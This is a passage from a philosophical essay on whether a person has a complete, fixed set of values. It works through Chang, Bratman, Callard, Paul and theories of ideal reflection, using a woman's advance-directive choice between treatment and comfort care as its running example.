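Someone who picks has concluded that the options are equally good. Someone who *plumps* chooses without reaching any conclusion, and Chang holds that she is no longer acting as a rational agent. Someone who *drifts* takes an option, perhaps because it is the easiest or will please her parents, without standing behind anything about it. Chang remarks that "law schools are populated with drifters", but she considers drifting rational.

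Raz disagrees about incomparable options. He thinks that if a pear and a banana are incomparable, wanting the pear is not a reason that bears on how they compare, but it can still make it rational to take the pear. Chang objects that if the want matters, it should have counted from the start, and the pear would then have been better. If it does not matter, she argues, bringing it in later changes the question.

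If the woman picks or plumps, she neither discovers nor creates anything about her values. That might be enough for pneumonia, since her doctors would have their instruction. But if she later had a kidney infection that the form did not mention, they could infer nothing from her tick. She could tell them the merits of the option she took, but not why those merits had counted for more than the other option's.

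### Creating a reason by committing to an option

Most philosophers hold that people discover their reasons. Someone facing a snake has a reason to stand still whether or not she realises it, an example of Derek Parfit's that Chang uses in *3 Dogmas of Normativity*. She calls such reasons *given*, whether they come from what is valuable or from what a person happens to want. She argues that people can also create reasons, which she calls *will-based*. Her argument has four steps:

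1. Sometimes a person's given reasons run out, so that they favour neither option and do not make the two equally good.
2. She can then commit herself to some feature of one option.
3. Her commitment makes that feature a new reason for her to take the option.
4. Counting the new reason along with the given ones, she may now have most reason to take it.

The graduate and a classmate with exactly the same given reasons might commit themselves to different values without either making a mistake. She might commit herself to intellectual excitement and so have most reason to become a philosopher, while he commits himself to financial security and so has most reason to become a lawyer.

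Chang (2013), in *Commitments, Reasons, and the Will*, uses the plot of a romantic film to explain what she means by a commitment. Jill is waiting for Jack, a carefree bachelor, to settle for himself that she is the one, which he can do alone and without telling anybody. A sincere promise to love and cherish her, made in the way he might promise to meet her for lunch, would not be what she is waiting for. A commitment is also more than a belief, since a friend can believe that someone's relationship with her partner is uniquely valuable without being committed to that partner. People can make commitments without noticing, as when a woman finds after some years that all her plans include a certain man and that she would give him a kidney.

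The third step is the controversial one. Chang (2020), in *Do We Have Normative Powers?*, compares committing with inventing a word. If someone stipulates that "vallume" means beautiful, hidden light, it means that because she said so, and she makes a mistake if she uses it for anything else without changing the stipulation. Likewise, someone who has committed herself to a reason and then ignores it is open to criticism. Chang adds that to commit is to will something to be a reason, and that willing this presupposes that it can succeed.

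The comparison shows that saying something is so can sometimes make it so, but people settle the meanings of words by convention, and it is not obvious that they can settle reasons that way. The point about success is also weak as it stands, because someone who casts a spell presupposes that spells can work, and that doesn't make it true.

If Chang is right, the woman can create part of the answer. She might commit herself to being treated, until she dies, as someone whose life is worth saving. That would give her a reason to ask for antibiotics, and her doctors would know what to do about the kidney infection. But Chang says in *Hard Choices* that the effects of a commitment depend entirely on the person's will, and that she can undo it a moment later if she can no longer stand behind it. By the time the form applies, the woman may have forgotten her commitment, and the reason it created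 may have lapsed just when it is needed. Her doctors would still have a reason to follow her written instructions, as they would to keep a promise to her, but that reason would be given rather than created by her commitment.

### Whether people could create any reason they liked

If willing creates reasons, people might be able to will themselves reasons to do terrible things. The philosopher G. A. Cohen raised this problem for Christine Korsgaard, who traces all reasons for action to the will. He pointed out that a Mafioso could will himself a reason to shoot off his rival's kneecaps.

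Chang (2013), in *Grounding practical normativity*, replies that given reasons determine whether a commitment can settle a choice, and that no commitment can reverse them. Suppose someone can spend her holiday bonus on a faster laptop or donate it to Oxfam. If her given reasons favour the donation, committing herself to the extra speed can strengthen the case for the laptop, but she should still donate. If her given reasons have run out, the same commitment may make the laptop the better choice. The Mafioso is like the person whose given reasons favour the donation. Committing himself to revenge gives him some additional reason to shoot, which Chang accepts because she thinks reasons are easy to come by, but he still has most reason not to.

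An awkward consequence of the reply is that a lifelong devotion to computing could not make the laptop the right choice if the given reasons favour the donation even slightly, whereas a commitment made a minute ago might if those reasons have run out. The right choice can therefore depend on exactly where the given reasons run out, and people are often unsure of that.

Elson, in *What Does Incommensurability Tell Us About Agency?*, grants that the reply deals with murder but thinks it leaves a deeper worry unanswered. If he promises someone £10, he has a reason to hand it over because he has created a new fact, the promise. Chang holds that people can make an existing fact into a reason simply by willing it, and anyone who doubts this will doubt it just as much where the given reasons have run out. This seems right, because Chang only restricts where such a power would operate, and that restriction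 is not evidence that people have it.

A further objection is that a person would need a reason to commit herself to one thing rather than another, then a reason for that reason, and so on. Chang answers that a person can have a given reason to commit herself instead of tossing a coin, such as the value of being in control of her own life, but that nothing guides her towards philosophy rather than law when she commits. Chang compares asking for a reason at that point to asking someone what reason she had to flinch rather than laugh when startled.

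This stops the regress, but it makes commitment look like an earlier act of picking. The graduate picks which reason to create and then chooses for that reason. Chang would say that someone who commits puts herself behind an option, which a shopper picking a can of beans does not do. If so, the difference lies mainly in what follows, since the graduate now has something to live up to.

Chang's account also allows people to discover commitments they have already made. She describes Jane, who thinks of herself as a free spirit and believes she should be a painter. But without realising it, Jane has put financial security first whenever her given reasons ran out, so she has most reason to become a banker. The woman with the form may similarly have committed herself to prolonging life years ago, perhaps while nursing her mother, and not have noticed yet.

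### Why people go on deliberating

If neither option is worse, a person may take either, so it is puzzling that she would keep agonising. Someone looking for a house might narrow her search to a small place near work and a larger one further out, and conclude that neither is better. Most people would then keep thinking rather than roll a die, and we do not usually consider them irrational for it.

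As Elson reconstructs it, Chang used this observation in a 2009 paper to support her own view. Once a shopper knows that two cans are equally good, further deliberation is a waste of time. But the house-hunter's deliberation does not seem wasted, even after she has found all the reasons there are. So she must be doing something other than finding reasons, and Chang suggests that she is creating them.

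An obvious objection is that the house-hunter may sensibly be checking for something they missed. Chang replies, again appealing to practical certainty, that people can be sure enough their reasons have run out that it would be irrational to act as if they hadn't.

Elson answers that someone can deliberate about a question without acting as if it were still in doubt. He imagines a prisoner who must wait an hour before he can escape. The prisoner is certain that hitting a guard with a flowerpot will be better than locking him in the bathroom, but it still makes sense for him to go over the plan, to reassure himself and prepare for surprises. Elson himself once kept comparing travel insurance policies after finding the one he believed was best, which he then bought. But a shopper who cannot rank a bigger bunch of bananas against a riper, less bruised one would be foolish to go home for a notebook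 and scales. Whether further deliberation is worthwhile depends on the effort it takes and the benefit it might bring, not on whether the options can be ranked.

He also thinks that people hesitate because vagueness is puzzling. Most people would hesitate for some time if they were asked to point out the shortest tall man in a crowded room and were charged £1 for every extra millimetre, although there is no exact answer. In his view, it may be indeterminate which house someone has most reason to buy, because it is indeterminate how many minutes of commuting she would accept for another square metre.

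If reasons depend on desires, a person in that position can still change her reasons by changing her desires. She could see a therapist who strengthened one desire or the other. But this is an ordinary causal process, and it can go wrong. Someone who studies factory farming to make herself want vegan food may only become hardened to what she learns.

Elson's examples show that continued deliberation is poor evidence that people create reasons, but not that people can't create them. If the woman is still thinking about her form after a month, she may be creating a reason, checking for one, or just feeling puzzled, and she probably couldn't tell which.

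### Policies about what to give weight to

Michael Bratman, a philosopher of action, gives an account of how people settle such matters without having to create reasons by willing. He starts from the fact that people make plans. Someone who intends to visit her sister on Friday has settled what she will do that day. She can arrange other things around the visit, and she normally won't reopen the question unless something new comes up. A *policy* is a general intention of this kind, such as an intention to exercise every morning.

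In the essays collected in *Structures of Agency* (2007), Bratman discusses policies about what to give weight to in deliberation. A person may think that scholarship and political work are both worth a lifetime, and that neither is better, so her value judgements do not determine how to spend her evenings. She can adopt a policy of giving scholarship more weight when the two compete, without thinking that a colleague with the opposite policy is mistaken. Bratman thinks such policies help to determine where a person stands, because they tie together her thought and action over many years.

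The woman could do the same by making it her policy to give life at least as much weight as dignity. That would be enough to rank treatment at home above comfort care, and it would keep her from making a series of changes to her form that were each permissible but together left her worse off.

On this account she neither discovers how much each value weighs nor gives herself a new reason in Chang's sense. In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), Bratman denied that intending to do something is in itself a reason to do it, because people could then justify a foolish act by intending it. A person instead has a reason to be reasonably steady. Sartre's student would be no use to his mother or to the Free French if he changed his mind every morning, even if each day's decision were permissible by itself.

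Chang holds that a commitment cannot consist in a policy. She also distinguishes commitments from what decision theorists call resolute choice, which is following a plan because one adopted it earlier. Commitments in her sense do not bind a person's future. Her account may well describe an engagement to marry more accurately than a policy would, since people do have second thoughts. But steadiness matters more for a form that has to last twenty years, so a policy seems the better model there.

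But a policy can keep an arbitrary answer steady as well as a considered one. The students who priced wine and keyboards were also steady after an arbitrary start. The woman would have an advantage over them, because she would know she had adopted a policy and could reconsider it, though eventually she will lose that ability. Bratman's reasons for steadiness concern a person governing her own life over time, and someone with severe dementia may be unable to do this. Her doctors would then have to decide whether a policy still has authority over a patient who can neither follow it nor give it up.

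### Working towards a value one only partly grasps

Chang and Bratman both describe people who understand their options well enough to commit to one, whereas Agnes Callard's *Aspiration* (2018) is about people who do not. Her example is a student who enrols in a music appreciation class even though classical music bores her. The student suspects that there is something in the music that she cannot yet hear, and she wants to become someone who can.

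Her reason for listening is hard to identify. If she listens for a good grade, or to impress a friend, we can explain it by values she already has, but we leave out her interest in the music. If we say she listens because the music is valuable in itself, we credit her with an appreciation she is trying to acquire. Callard argues that she acts on a *proleptic* reason, one that anticipates a value she is still learning to see. She grasps that value well enough to start, and she knows her grasp is incomplete. When she finds a slow movement dull, she takes this as a fault in her listening and tries again, though she may have to promise herself chocolate to reach the end.

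Callard calls this *aspiration* and contrasts it with ambition. An ambitious student who wants to be rich already understands what he is after. An aspirant expects her idea of the goal to improve as she approaches it, and she defers to the person she hopes to become. On Callard's account she is therefore learning a value rather than discovering one she already holds, as Jane might discover her commitment to security. She also cannot make the value worth having by deciding that it is. Learning it takes months or years, whereas someone can adopt a policy in an afternoon.

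While a person is changing her values, she has neither quite her old ones nor quite her new ones. In *Backsliding and Bad Faith* (Journal of Ethics & Social Philosophy, 2023), Justin White describes Samantha, who resolves to stop apologising when she has done nothing wrong. She now thinks of herself as someone who stands her ground, but when voices rise, an apology still seems called for, and she apologises. White argues that we should not identify her simply with her resolution or her behaviour. She differs from someone who has no interest in changing, partly because she is disappointed in herself. He admits that the two are easy to confuse, since a person in denial can also say "That's not who I really am".

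An aspirant can be mistaken about the value she is pursuing. The student might come to love the prestige of concert-going and mistake that for loving the music, or the music might be less valuable than she had hoped. She may find it hard to tell, because people tend to like things more once they have chosen them, and a year of effort may make her fond of almost anything. A recruit to a cult could also describe himself as working towards a value he does not yet fully grasp, and treat his doubts as a fault in himself.

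With music, at least, the student can check her progress. She notices things she used to miss, such as a theme returning in another key or the difference between a careful performance and a careless one, and other listeners can confirm that they are there. If she only felt warmer towards the music, she would have much less reason to think she had learned anything. Callard's account also requires that some things are worth valuing whether or not the learner values them yet. Someone who denies this will say that the student has only acquired a taste.

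The woman might aspire to be more at ease with dependence, and this would bear on her form. She hates being helped, but she remembers how easily her mother let others care for her, and she suspects that her mother understood something about dependence that she does not. She could begin by letting her daughter carry the shopping without arguing. If she is serious about this, a form that treats dependence as an indignity would preserve an attitude she is trying to outgrow, so she should write something provisional and return to it every year or two. Like Samantha, she may find that her reactions are slow to change after she has resolved to change them. She may also have no sign of progress as clear as hearing a theme return, apart from noticing things about being cared for that she used to overlook.

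### Choices that change the chooser

Some choices do not allow for gradual learning. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul discusses experiences that teach a person something she could not have known beforehand and also change what she cares about. Her main example is having a first child. She argues roughly as follows. To choose rationally in the ordinary way, a person compares how good each outcome would be for her. How good it would be to have a child depends largely on what it would be like for her, and she cannot know that until she has one. So she cannot choose by imagining each future and seeing which she prefers. Paul suggests that she instead ask whether she wants to find out who she would become.

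The main reply is that decision theory was designed to handle ignorance. As Richard Pettigrew and others have pointed out, a person who does not know how good parenthood would be for her can use what parents tell her to assign probabilities to its possible values. Suppose life without a child is worth 50 to her. From the reports of parents similar to her, she estimates a 0.7 chance that parenthood would be worth 80 and a 0.3 chance that it would be worth 20. Its expected value is then 0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 20 = 62, which is more than 50, so she should have a child.

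Paul objects that a woman who relied on this evidence would be deciding one of the most personal matters in her life from statistics about strangers, leaving out her own point of view. This does not seem a strong objection, because people rely on what others tell them about careers and cities they have never tried, and the decision is still theirs. The reply does answer the part of Paul's argument that rests on ignorance.

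It deals less well with changes in what a person cares about. Strohmaier and Messerli note in *Preference Change* that most decision theorists have assumed that preferences don't change. They ask how someone can choose a course of study if the course may change which career she prefers. They also count it as a change when a person who had no ranking of two options acquires one. That kind of change doesn't override an earlier ranking, but a new parent may come to reject a ranking she used to hold.

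Suppose the woman deciding whether to have a child knows that parenthood is worth 30 by her present values but would be worth 80 by the values she would have as a mother. Life without a child is worth 50 now and would still be worth 50 later, since her values would not have changed. Pettigrew has proposed that she take a weighted average of her present and future values. If the two count equally, parenthood scores 0.5 × 30 + 0.5 × 80 = 55, which is better than remaining childless. If her present values get a weight of 0.8, it scores 0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 80 = 40, which is worse. The options are equal when her present values get a weight of 0.6. So she needs a view of how much her future values should count, which the calculation does not provide. The calculation also assumes that both sets of values share a scale, which is as doubtful here as it was for rival moral views.

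Callard thinks Paul's picture of a single leap is misleading. Many people approach parenthood slowly, by looking after a nephew or watching friends with their children, and learn something of its value along the way. This reduces the problem for them, though it does not help people who become parents by accident.

Severe dementia is transformative in both of Paul's senses, and it is harder to reason about than parenthood. The woman can ask nurses whether their patients seem content, but she cannot ask former patients. She can't reasonably choose it to find out who she would become, because she may be unable to understand the answer. She also can't approach it as an aspirant, since the illness will take away abilities that learning requires. It may well give her new preferences, but if she no longer minds at eighty-five who feeds her, that won't be because she discovered she was wrong to mind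 or because someone persuaded her.

She therefore has to decide how to weigh life against dignity, and also whether her present wishes should still govern her care if she becomes a different person. She could write that her doctors should follow her present wishes even if she seems happy, or that signs of contentment should count for more than anything else on the form. If she leaves this out, her daughter will probably have to decide, and she is filling in the form partly to spare her children such decisions.

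## What a person would value after ideal reflection

If the woman leaves her form unfinished, her daughter may one day have to ask what her mother would have wanted. A defender of fixed values can say that this question has an answer. The woman may have no preference now between treatment and comfort care, but perhaps she would have one if she knew everything relevant and thought it through. On this view, her real values are the ones she would reach through good reflection, and her changing answers show only that she has not reflected enough.

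### Dispositions to answer

A glass vase is fragile even if nobody ever drops it. On a traditional account described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, calling it fragile means that it would shatter or crack if someone dropped or knocked it. Similarly, a lifelong resident of Germany who has never compared Wyoming with Nebraska may still be disposed to choose Wyoming. If values are dispositions of this kind, a person can have an answer to every question without having thought about any of them.

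However, the woman may have several answers to the same question. Suppose she would tick "comfort care" if her form first asked about dignity, and "treat" if it first asked about her grandchildren. Both dispositions are facts about her today, just as the vase's fragility is a fact about the vase. The survey about communist reporters suggests that such cases are common. The fixed-values model requires one answer from each person, but her dispositions give different answers depending on how she is asked.

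A defender could point out that a vase also reacts differently to a tap and to a hammer. But a harder blow never makes a vase less likely to break, so we can call it fragile if it breaks fairly easily, without saying exactly how easily. More thought, by contrast, does not push the woman's answer steadily in one direction. An hour with her daughter might move her towards treatment, and an hour visiting a ward might then move her back.

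A test can also change the thing it tests. Suppose a magician would turn a steel vase into glass the moment anyone dropped it. The vase would shatter, but it is not fragile now. *On Two Recent Defenses of The Simple Conditional Analysis of Disposition-Ascriptions* explains how David Lewis revised the traditional account in 1997 to handle such cases. On his version, the object must have some underlying property when the test begins, keep it long enough, and respond partly because of it. By that standard, the woman's answer after a year of reflection reveals a disposition she has today only if whatever produces the answer was in her at the start. If the year made her care more about dignity, her answer, like the vase's shattering, would not reveal a disposition she already had.

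### Brandt, Railton and Lewis on good conditions

Some philosophers define what is valuable by what people would want under improved conditions, an approach called idealization. They do so largely because people can be wrong about their own good. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, describes a woman who wants to marry her high school sweetheart, not knowing that they would be unhappy together, and someone who has no desire for pineapple but would love it if he tried it. Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, imagines wanting to see a man hanged and then learning that he is the defence attorney, not the accused. In each case, what the person would want with the missing information seems a better guide than what they want now.

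Richard Brandt, in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), wanted to explain what "good" means without assuming that anything in particular is good. As Velleman (1988) explains in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"*, Brandt proposes that a thing is good if it is rational to desire, and that it is rational to desire if a person would desire it after what he calls cognitive psychotherapy. She draws on the accepted science of her day, other facts supported by publicly accessible evidence, and logic. She repeatedly and vividly pictures each piece of this information that would have a specific effect on her desires, and nobody tells her what to value. Suppose the woman dreads a drip because of something she saw in a hospital as a child. If the dread would fade once she had pictured often enough how little a drip hurts, the dread is irrational in Brandt's sense, and she is mistaken to plan her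 care around it.

Peter Railton wanted to explain a person's *non-moral good*, meaning what is good for him rather than what morality requires of him. Shemmer (2011) quotes his definition in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*. By this definition, a person's good is what he would want himself to want or pursue if he considered his present situation while "fully and vividly informed about himself and his circumstances" and made no errors in his thinking or in choosing means to his ends.

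Shemmer explains why Railton asks what the informed self would want the actual person to want, rather than what the informed self would want for itself. An uneducated labourer might long to work on difficult theorems if he had studied mathematics and knew the joy of proving them, but that work would not necessarily be good for him as he is. His informed self knows that the actual labourer lacks this training, and might want him to want something quite different. On this account, people can be wrong about their good, just as they can be about their health. According to Zhuang's *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, Railton holds that non-moral value consists in natural facts that do not depend on anyone's opinion.

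Lewis's question was more general. Michael Smith (1989), who was working on a similar theory of moral rightness, notes that Lewis was analysing what it is for anything at all to be a value. *Dispositional theories of value* (1989) proposes that a thing of the right kind is a value exactly when we would be inclined to value it in ideal conditions. For Lewis, valuing a thing means desiring to desire it, and the ideal conditions are the fullest possible imaginative acquaintance with it. So a smoker who craves cigarettes but wishes he didn't crave them does not value smoking. Under this definition, a whole group can be mistaken about what is valuable if none of its members has imagined the thing properly. But the definition refers to what "we" would value, and people might not all respond alike. Egan (2012), in *Relativist Dispositional Theories of Value*, calls this a recurring problem for such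 theories.

If accounts like these work, they give defenders of fixed values much of what they need. There could be a fact about what the woman's informed self would want for her before anyone asks, and the wording of her form would not affect it. But Brandt and Railton were defining what is good for people, not describing the values people already hold. If her informed self would want her to want treatment while she cares only about comfort, treatment might be good for her, but it would be odd to say that she already values it. Railton did not promise completeness either, writing in *Moral Realism* (1986) that nobody can know in advance how determinately we can assess moral judgements.

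### Whether better conditions have more authority

David Enoch asked in 2005 why anyone who bases value on desire should idealize those desires at all. People change the battery in a watch because they want it to match the time, which does not depend on the watch. If the watch's reading determined the time, the watch could never be wrong, and nobody would have this reason to repair it. Enoch argues that improving desires likewise makes sense only if it helps them match facts about what is good that don't depend on desire. If there are such facts, then desires are not what makes things good.

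Sobel replies that a desire for something can rest on a false picture of it. He compares idealization to a careful test of which ice cream a person likes best. The tester might have her cleanse her palate between flavours, keep her equally hungry for each one, and vary the order in case a trace of toothpaste affects the first taste. These precautions let her respond to what each ice cream is really like, and the tester needs no opinion about which flavour she ought to prefer. Sobel also doubts that philosophers idealize to get the answers they want. Critics often complain that nobody could know what a fully informed person would choose, so someone trying to rig the result would be unlikely to choose this method.

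His reply seems right for pineapple and for the woman's beliefs about drips. But a tester can wash away the toothpaste because everyone agrees that it is not part of the ice cream. It is less clear which influences to remove in the case of the advance directive. When a question about her grandchildren makes the woman more inclined towards treatment, the question might be interfering with her judgement or reminding her of something that matters. To decide which, we would need a view about what ought to influence her, and an accurate picture of the two options does not include one.

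### What a fully informed self would have to know

Some choices are between lives that would each make someone a different kind of person. Rosati (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, mentions the choice between a religious and a secular life, and between a life in business and one in the arts. In a review of her paper, Norlin (1995) contrasts these choices with choosing an ice cream flavour. Someone who eats liquorice ends up with the same tastes she would have had if she had eaten peach. But a person who spends her life attending to other people's feelings develops sensibilities that a thick-skinned person lacks, and each needs to be a certain kind of person to appreciate her own life. An adviser who could fully appreciate both lives would have to change character so completely between them that she would have no character of her own from which to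 prefer either. Norlin thinks Rosati has shown that such an adviser is very hard to imagine, but not that she is impossible.

Sobel raised a related difficulty in 1994, which the pseudonymous writer Gwern reconstructs in *Against utilitarianism*. If living a certain life teaches a person things she could not learn in any other way, a fully informed self must have lived every life open to her. If she lives them one after another and remembers them all, she cannot live the later ones as the actual person would. Someone who remembers forty years of gambling, for example, cannot live the life of a nun who has never been tempted. If she instead forgets each life before she starts the next, she can judge each of them from the inside, but her judgements may conflict, and she has no standpoint from which to settle the conflict.

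Gwern answers that the argument requires an ideal judge who never makes a mistake, a standard no ethical theory could meet. Among the replies Gwern collects, Stephen Campbell suggests comparing lives two at a time and accepting a rough ranking, as people do with ice cream. Anton Tupa denies that a judge needs to adopt the point of view of a life to assess it. These replies may be enough for a theory of well-being, which can tolerate some imprecision. They help a defender of fixed values less, because a rough ranking may leave out the close comparisons that people find hard.

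Removing a person's limitations may remove what made her care about things. Murphy (1999) quotes Sobel's remark that these limitations "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value". The woman minds being fed by a stranger partly because she has one life and one body and has looked after both for sixty years. An idealized version of her who remembered ten thousand lives, and being fed by someone in many of them, might not see why it mattered.

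Velleman's objection concerns the word "vividly" in Brandt's account. The same facts can be represented in different ways, and their effect on someone's desires may depend on the representation. The woman could learn what happens to patients who get antibiotics from a table of survival rates, a film shot on a ward, or a novel told by a patient's wife. All three might be accurate. A patient may reasonably take her doctor's choice of words as a hint, but a woman who already has all the information learns nothing more from whether it comes in a table or a film. If the table and the film still lead her to different preferences, Brandt's definition determines which preference is rational only if one form of representation is the correct one.

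Even if a fully informed self is possible, the actual person may have no reason to listen to her. Rosati argues that what is good for someone must connect with what she cares about. In Norlin's example, a tactless woman tells her friends about all their faults. To understand how this feels to them, her ideal adviser needs empathy, which the woman lacks. The woman may therefore be no more moved by the adviser's wishes than someone who hates chocolate would be by those of a chocolate-loving version of himself. Rosati does accept that an adviser has some authority if she addresses the concerns that made the person want advice.

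Shemmer adds a case in which the informed self undergoes a religious conversion that the information permits but does not require. Once converted, he wants the actual person to convert too, although this would be unreasonable from that person's point of view. Requiring the informed self to be benevolent in order to prevent such cases would make the account circular, because being benevolent towards someone means aiming at what is good for them, which is what the account was supposed to define. Shemmer proposes that the informed self should give only advice that he could in principle justify to the actual person, or to somebody that person has good reason to trust.

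Most of these objections apply to full information, not to modest improvements. Norlin and Murphy both point out that a theory could require less. For example, we could ask what the woman would want after a month of honest conversation with a good doctor and an old friend. She could understand the person she would be after that month, and would probably trust her. But what she would want could depend on which good doctor she talked to and how she spent the month.

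### Choosing the conditions

Anyone who bases value on ideal reflection has to say which conditions count as ideal. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who for some time treated this kind of view as his best guess about value, finds a problem with each way of specifying those conditions.

We could choose the conditions for ideal reflection without consulting the person. Full information may not resolve her conflicts, though it looks like the most neutral condition. On the Humean view, no one can work out from facts alone what to want for its own sake. Carlsmith argues that if this is true of the facts a person has now, it will still be true when she has all of them. The woman could know everything about dementia and still have no idea how to weigh dignity against life. We could also require her to be calm, empathetic or imaginative, but those requirements reflect somebody's opinion about which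 of her reactions should count.

Or we could let the person choose which way of reflecting counts. Perhaps the woman trusts what she thinks in the morning, after talking to her daughter. But people can be as unsure about how to reflect as about anything else, and she may trust her first reaction just as much. This approach also treats her present opinion about how to reflect as her only opinion that can't be wrong. Someone who preferred to stop thinking before he learned anything unwelcome would, by definition, be right to stop there.

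The remaining possibility is to use the conditions she would pick under ideal conditions. This is circular, like defining the best voting system as the one that would win an election held under the best voting system. Requiring that people who have gone through a procedure approve of it doesn't help much, because a successful cult passes that test. Carlsmith also considers having ten copies of himself think for a thousand years while ten others check every step. He sees no reason to stop there, since a hundred copies might catch a mistake that ten had missed. Any of these arrangements could give good advice. The regress is a problem only if the copies' conclusions are supposed to make something valuable for him.

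He also thinks a fully informed self would be alien. No human brain could hold all that information, so he imagines a version of himself with a galaxy-sized brain. It wants to fill the world with patterns of light bouncing between tiny mirrors, for reasons it cannot explain to him, and says that creating a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. He would agree if he became this being, but he cannot tell from that whether the change would educate or corrupt him. If people's values were written down inside them, like a robot's instruction to make paperclips, he could check whether the being had kept his. But then he could read his values directly and would not need the being's opinion.

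### Two books in a different order

Carlsmith suggests that the order in which someone learns things may affect which values she ends up with, even if she eventually learns them all. A simple model of the woman's reading shows how this could happen. In the earlier example, the weight she gives to continued life could be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6. Suppose it is now 0.5, which makes hospital treatment and comfort care equal in value. She is about to read two books, both entirely true. One is a memoir by a man who was glad of every year he had with his wife after she developed dementia, and it would persuade a completely receptive reader to adopt a weight of 0.9. The other is an essay by a nurse in favour of letting such patients die, and it would persuade the same reader to adopt a weight of 0.1.

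Like most people, she is more open to views that are close to her own. If a book's weight is within 0.4 of hers, she moves halfway towards it. If it is further away, she finds the author hard to sympathise with and moves only a tenth of the way.

| Order | At the start | After one book | After both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memoir, then essay | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.64 |
| Essay, then memoir | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.36 |

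With a weight of 0.64, hospital treatment scores 6.2 and comfort care about 5.1, so she would choose treatment. With a weight of 0.36, treatment scores 4.8 and comfort care about 5.9, so she would choose comfort care, even though she has read the same pages. If she rereads both books in the same order as before, the weights move further apart, to about 0.70 and 0.30, and after many readings they settle near 0.75 and 0.25. So we cannot assume that more reflection would lead her two possible selves to agree.

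A defender might call the influence of order a bias and propose averaging the results over all possible orders. The average here is 0.5, which is a tie, although whichever order she actually followed would have left her with a clear preference. Averaging is also another choice of conditions, and she might not accept it. The defender could instead argue that real people do not form preferences this way, since the rule for how she reads is invented. Some real effects of this kind do fade, including most of the shifts in the students' views about job offers, but the effect of an arbitrary first price did not. The definitions of Brandt, Railton and Lewis do not settle whether careful readers would converge, which is a question about psychology.

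### Too many ideal selves

The philosopher Horne argues that, once desires are idealized, this problem is no less serious for people who base value on desire than for those who believe in objective values. There are many objectively worthwhile lives, and it may be impossible to rank them, whereas a person's desires at least seem to come in different strengths. But idealization adds options as well as excluding them. Someone who learns that his glass contains petrol instead of gin no longer wants to drink it, but a person who has never heard of kiwi fruit has some reason to try one if he would love it. The same goes for countless hobbies, careers and friendships he has never considered.

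Horne's main example is a woman called Greenie, who wants health, good company and interesting work, and cares above all about the environment. With full information she might become a conservationist, a marine biologist, a climate scientist or an investor in green technology. She might also become an eco-terrorist who finds the work absorbing and loves her comrades. If a single ideal self can appreciate all these lives and likes them equally, it gives her no reason to choose one over another. If no single self can appreciate them all, she has several ideal selves, some of whom will be horrified by others, and her present desires do not determine which she should obey.

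She could follow the ideal self that is most like her present self. But Horne points out that we could measure likeness by how many of her present desires an ideal self keeps, how strong they are, or how long she has had them, and each measure might favour a different self. The proposal also gives special authority to her present outlook, whose mistakes were the reason for idealizing.

Horne also considers letting the ideal selves vote. The result would then depend on the voting rule, as the woman's form shows. Suppose that 55 of her 100 ideal selves rank comfort care first, treatment at home second and treatment in hospital last, while the other 45 rank treatment at home first, hospital second and comfort care last. If each self votes for its favourite, comfort care wins by 55 to 45. The Borda count, one of the rules Horne discusses, here gives two points for a first place and one for a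 second, so treatment at home beats comfort care by 145 points (55 × 1 + 45 × 2) to 110 (55 × 2). There is also no obvious way to count ideal selves, since they are not separate people. Horne is confident that a suitable rule exists, but objects that ordinary people could never work out the result and might not care about it if they did.

Horne's own solution compares the ideal self to a trustee, who uses her own judgement on behalf of the person who put her in charge rather than simply carrying out instructions. Horne asks us to imagine the actual person surveying all her ideal selves and choosing which to put in charge. She should then do whatever that self would want her to do. This gives the last word to the ill-informed person whose desires needed correcting, which may seem strange, but Horne replies that she can't choose badly because all the candidates are fully informed and coherent.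 Horne thinks people already do something like this when they turn down a job because they would not like the person it would make them.

This seems a sensible way to think about a career, but it does not reveal a fixed set of values. Horne acknowledges that the solution works only if there is a definite fact about which ideal self the person would choose. Yet the woman might choose whichever self she met first, the one who asks for antibiotics or the one who refuses them. The defence began by claiming that she is disposed to answer one way, and Horne's solution depends on the same claim about a harder question. If she simply decides, she is settling her values, much as a graduate does on Chang's account when he commits himself to law. Carlsmith similarly treats his possible selves as advisers and thinks it is up to him which of them to follow, if any, even when they all agree.

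### What all the ideal selves would agree on

A more modest defence is to accept that a person has many ideal selves and to count as her values only what all the acceptable ones agree on. Carlsmith thinks his plausible ideal selves would agree on some things, since none of them would devote his life to eating bricks. In the example of the two books, suppose the woman's acceptable selves give continued life any weight from 0.25 to 0.75. They all prefer treatment at home to treatment in hospital, by 0.4 points. If she asked for hospital treatment because she had never heard of the visiting nurse, we could call that a mistake about her own good without settling anything else about her values.

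Her informed selves disagree about the choice she finds hard. At a weight of 0.25, comfort care scores 6.25 and treatment at home scores 4.65, but at 0.75, comfort care scores 4.75 and treatment at home scores 7.15. A reader who commented on Gwern's summary draws the natural conclusion that if some informed selves recommend one life and others recommend another, the two lives are incomparable for that person. This is the same structure as a set of utility functions that disagree. Her values may then be determinate where her selves agree, but they are incomplete. On this definition, there is no fact for her to be uncertain about where her selves disagree.

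How much her possible selves agree on also depends on which of them we accept. Treatment at home scores higher than comfort care at any weight above 0.45. The selves who read the memoir first would all choose treatment, and those who read the essay first would all choose comfort care, so admitting only one group would make the choice unanimous. A very inclusive rule could leave too little agreement. If we counted every coherent set of aims she could be brought to hold, one of her selves might come to love hospitals for their own sake, and then even the preference for treatment at home would no longer be unanimous.

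Even if all her idealized selves agreed, they could also be wrong about what she cared about. Carlsmith suggests there could be an idea so seductive that every version of him would adopt it while becoming fully informed. Like the patients of the persuasive doctor, they would agree only because the same influence had affected them all. To exclude such influences, we would again need to know which changes count as learning.

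The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky applied a similar idea to humanity as a whole in 2004. Under his proposal, *coherent extrapolated volition*, a very powerful AI system would act on what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be. It would do so where their wishes converged, but Yudkowsky says they might not. In that case, the system would have no shared wish to act on, and somebody would have to decide what it should do instead.

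## The argument against a complete, fixed set of values

If even a person's ideal selves can disagree about a question, reflection may not supply the one answer that the fixed-values model credits her with. Together with the evidence from surveys and choices, this suggests an argument against the model:

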